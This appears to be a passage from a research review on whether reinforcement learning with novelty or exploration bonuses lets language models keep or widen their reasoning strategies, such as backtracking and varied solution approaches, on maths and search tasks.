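Maniparambil and colleagues' results best fit the view that the novelty bonus preserves behaviour the model already has. Before reinforcement learning, they trained the model on puzzle solutions from a stronger model, which taught it to try out tentative ideas and to backtrack. Plain GSPO then reduced tentative ideas from 2.0 to 0.6 per answer on hard mathematics problems, and backtracking from 0.41 to 0.08. With the novelty bonus, the figures were 1.2 and 0.41, so the model kept much of this behaviour but did not increase it. The link between this behaviour and accuracy is weak. Of the 24 successful attempts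 on the 16 problems that only the model with the bonus solved, just 3 combined a tentative idea with backtracking within three consecutive steps.

Tuyls and colleagues measured how likely the original model was to produce the trained models' answers. After GRPO training, answers were about as likely as before or more likely, while training with the hidden-state bonus led to less likely answers. They interpret this as evidence that the bonus goes beyond sharpening. However, unusual wording can also make an answer unlikely, so the measurement does not establish that the model learned new methods.

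ExpDis provides stronger evidence of added variety. A classifier trained to recognise different approaches found about 6.4 groups of solutions in 64 answers from the original Qwen3-1.7B, 6.1 after DAPO and 9.2 after ExpDis. Pass@64 also rose well above the original model's. However, the original model might have produced the same approaches in a larger sample.

Zhai and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning does expand what agents can do. On 100 questions that required dependent searches, the agent trained with plain task reward solved five that the original model failed in all 64 attempts, and failed one that the original model solved. Such small numbers could easily arise by chance. They themselves also describe the change as a shift towards strategies the original model already had. On the five newly solved questions, the original model usually found the first relevant paragraph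 but did not use it correctly to choose the next search. The trained agent began with almost the same search but then used what it found correctly.
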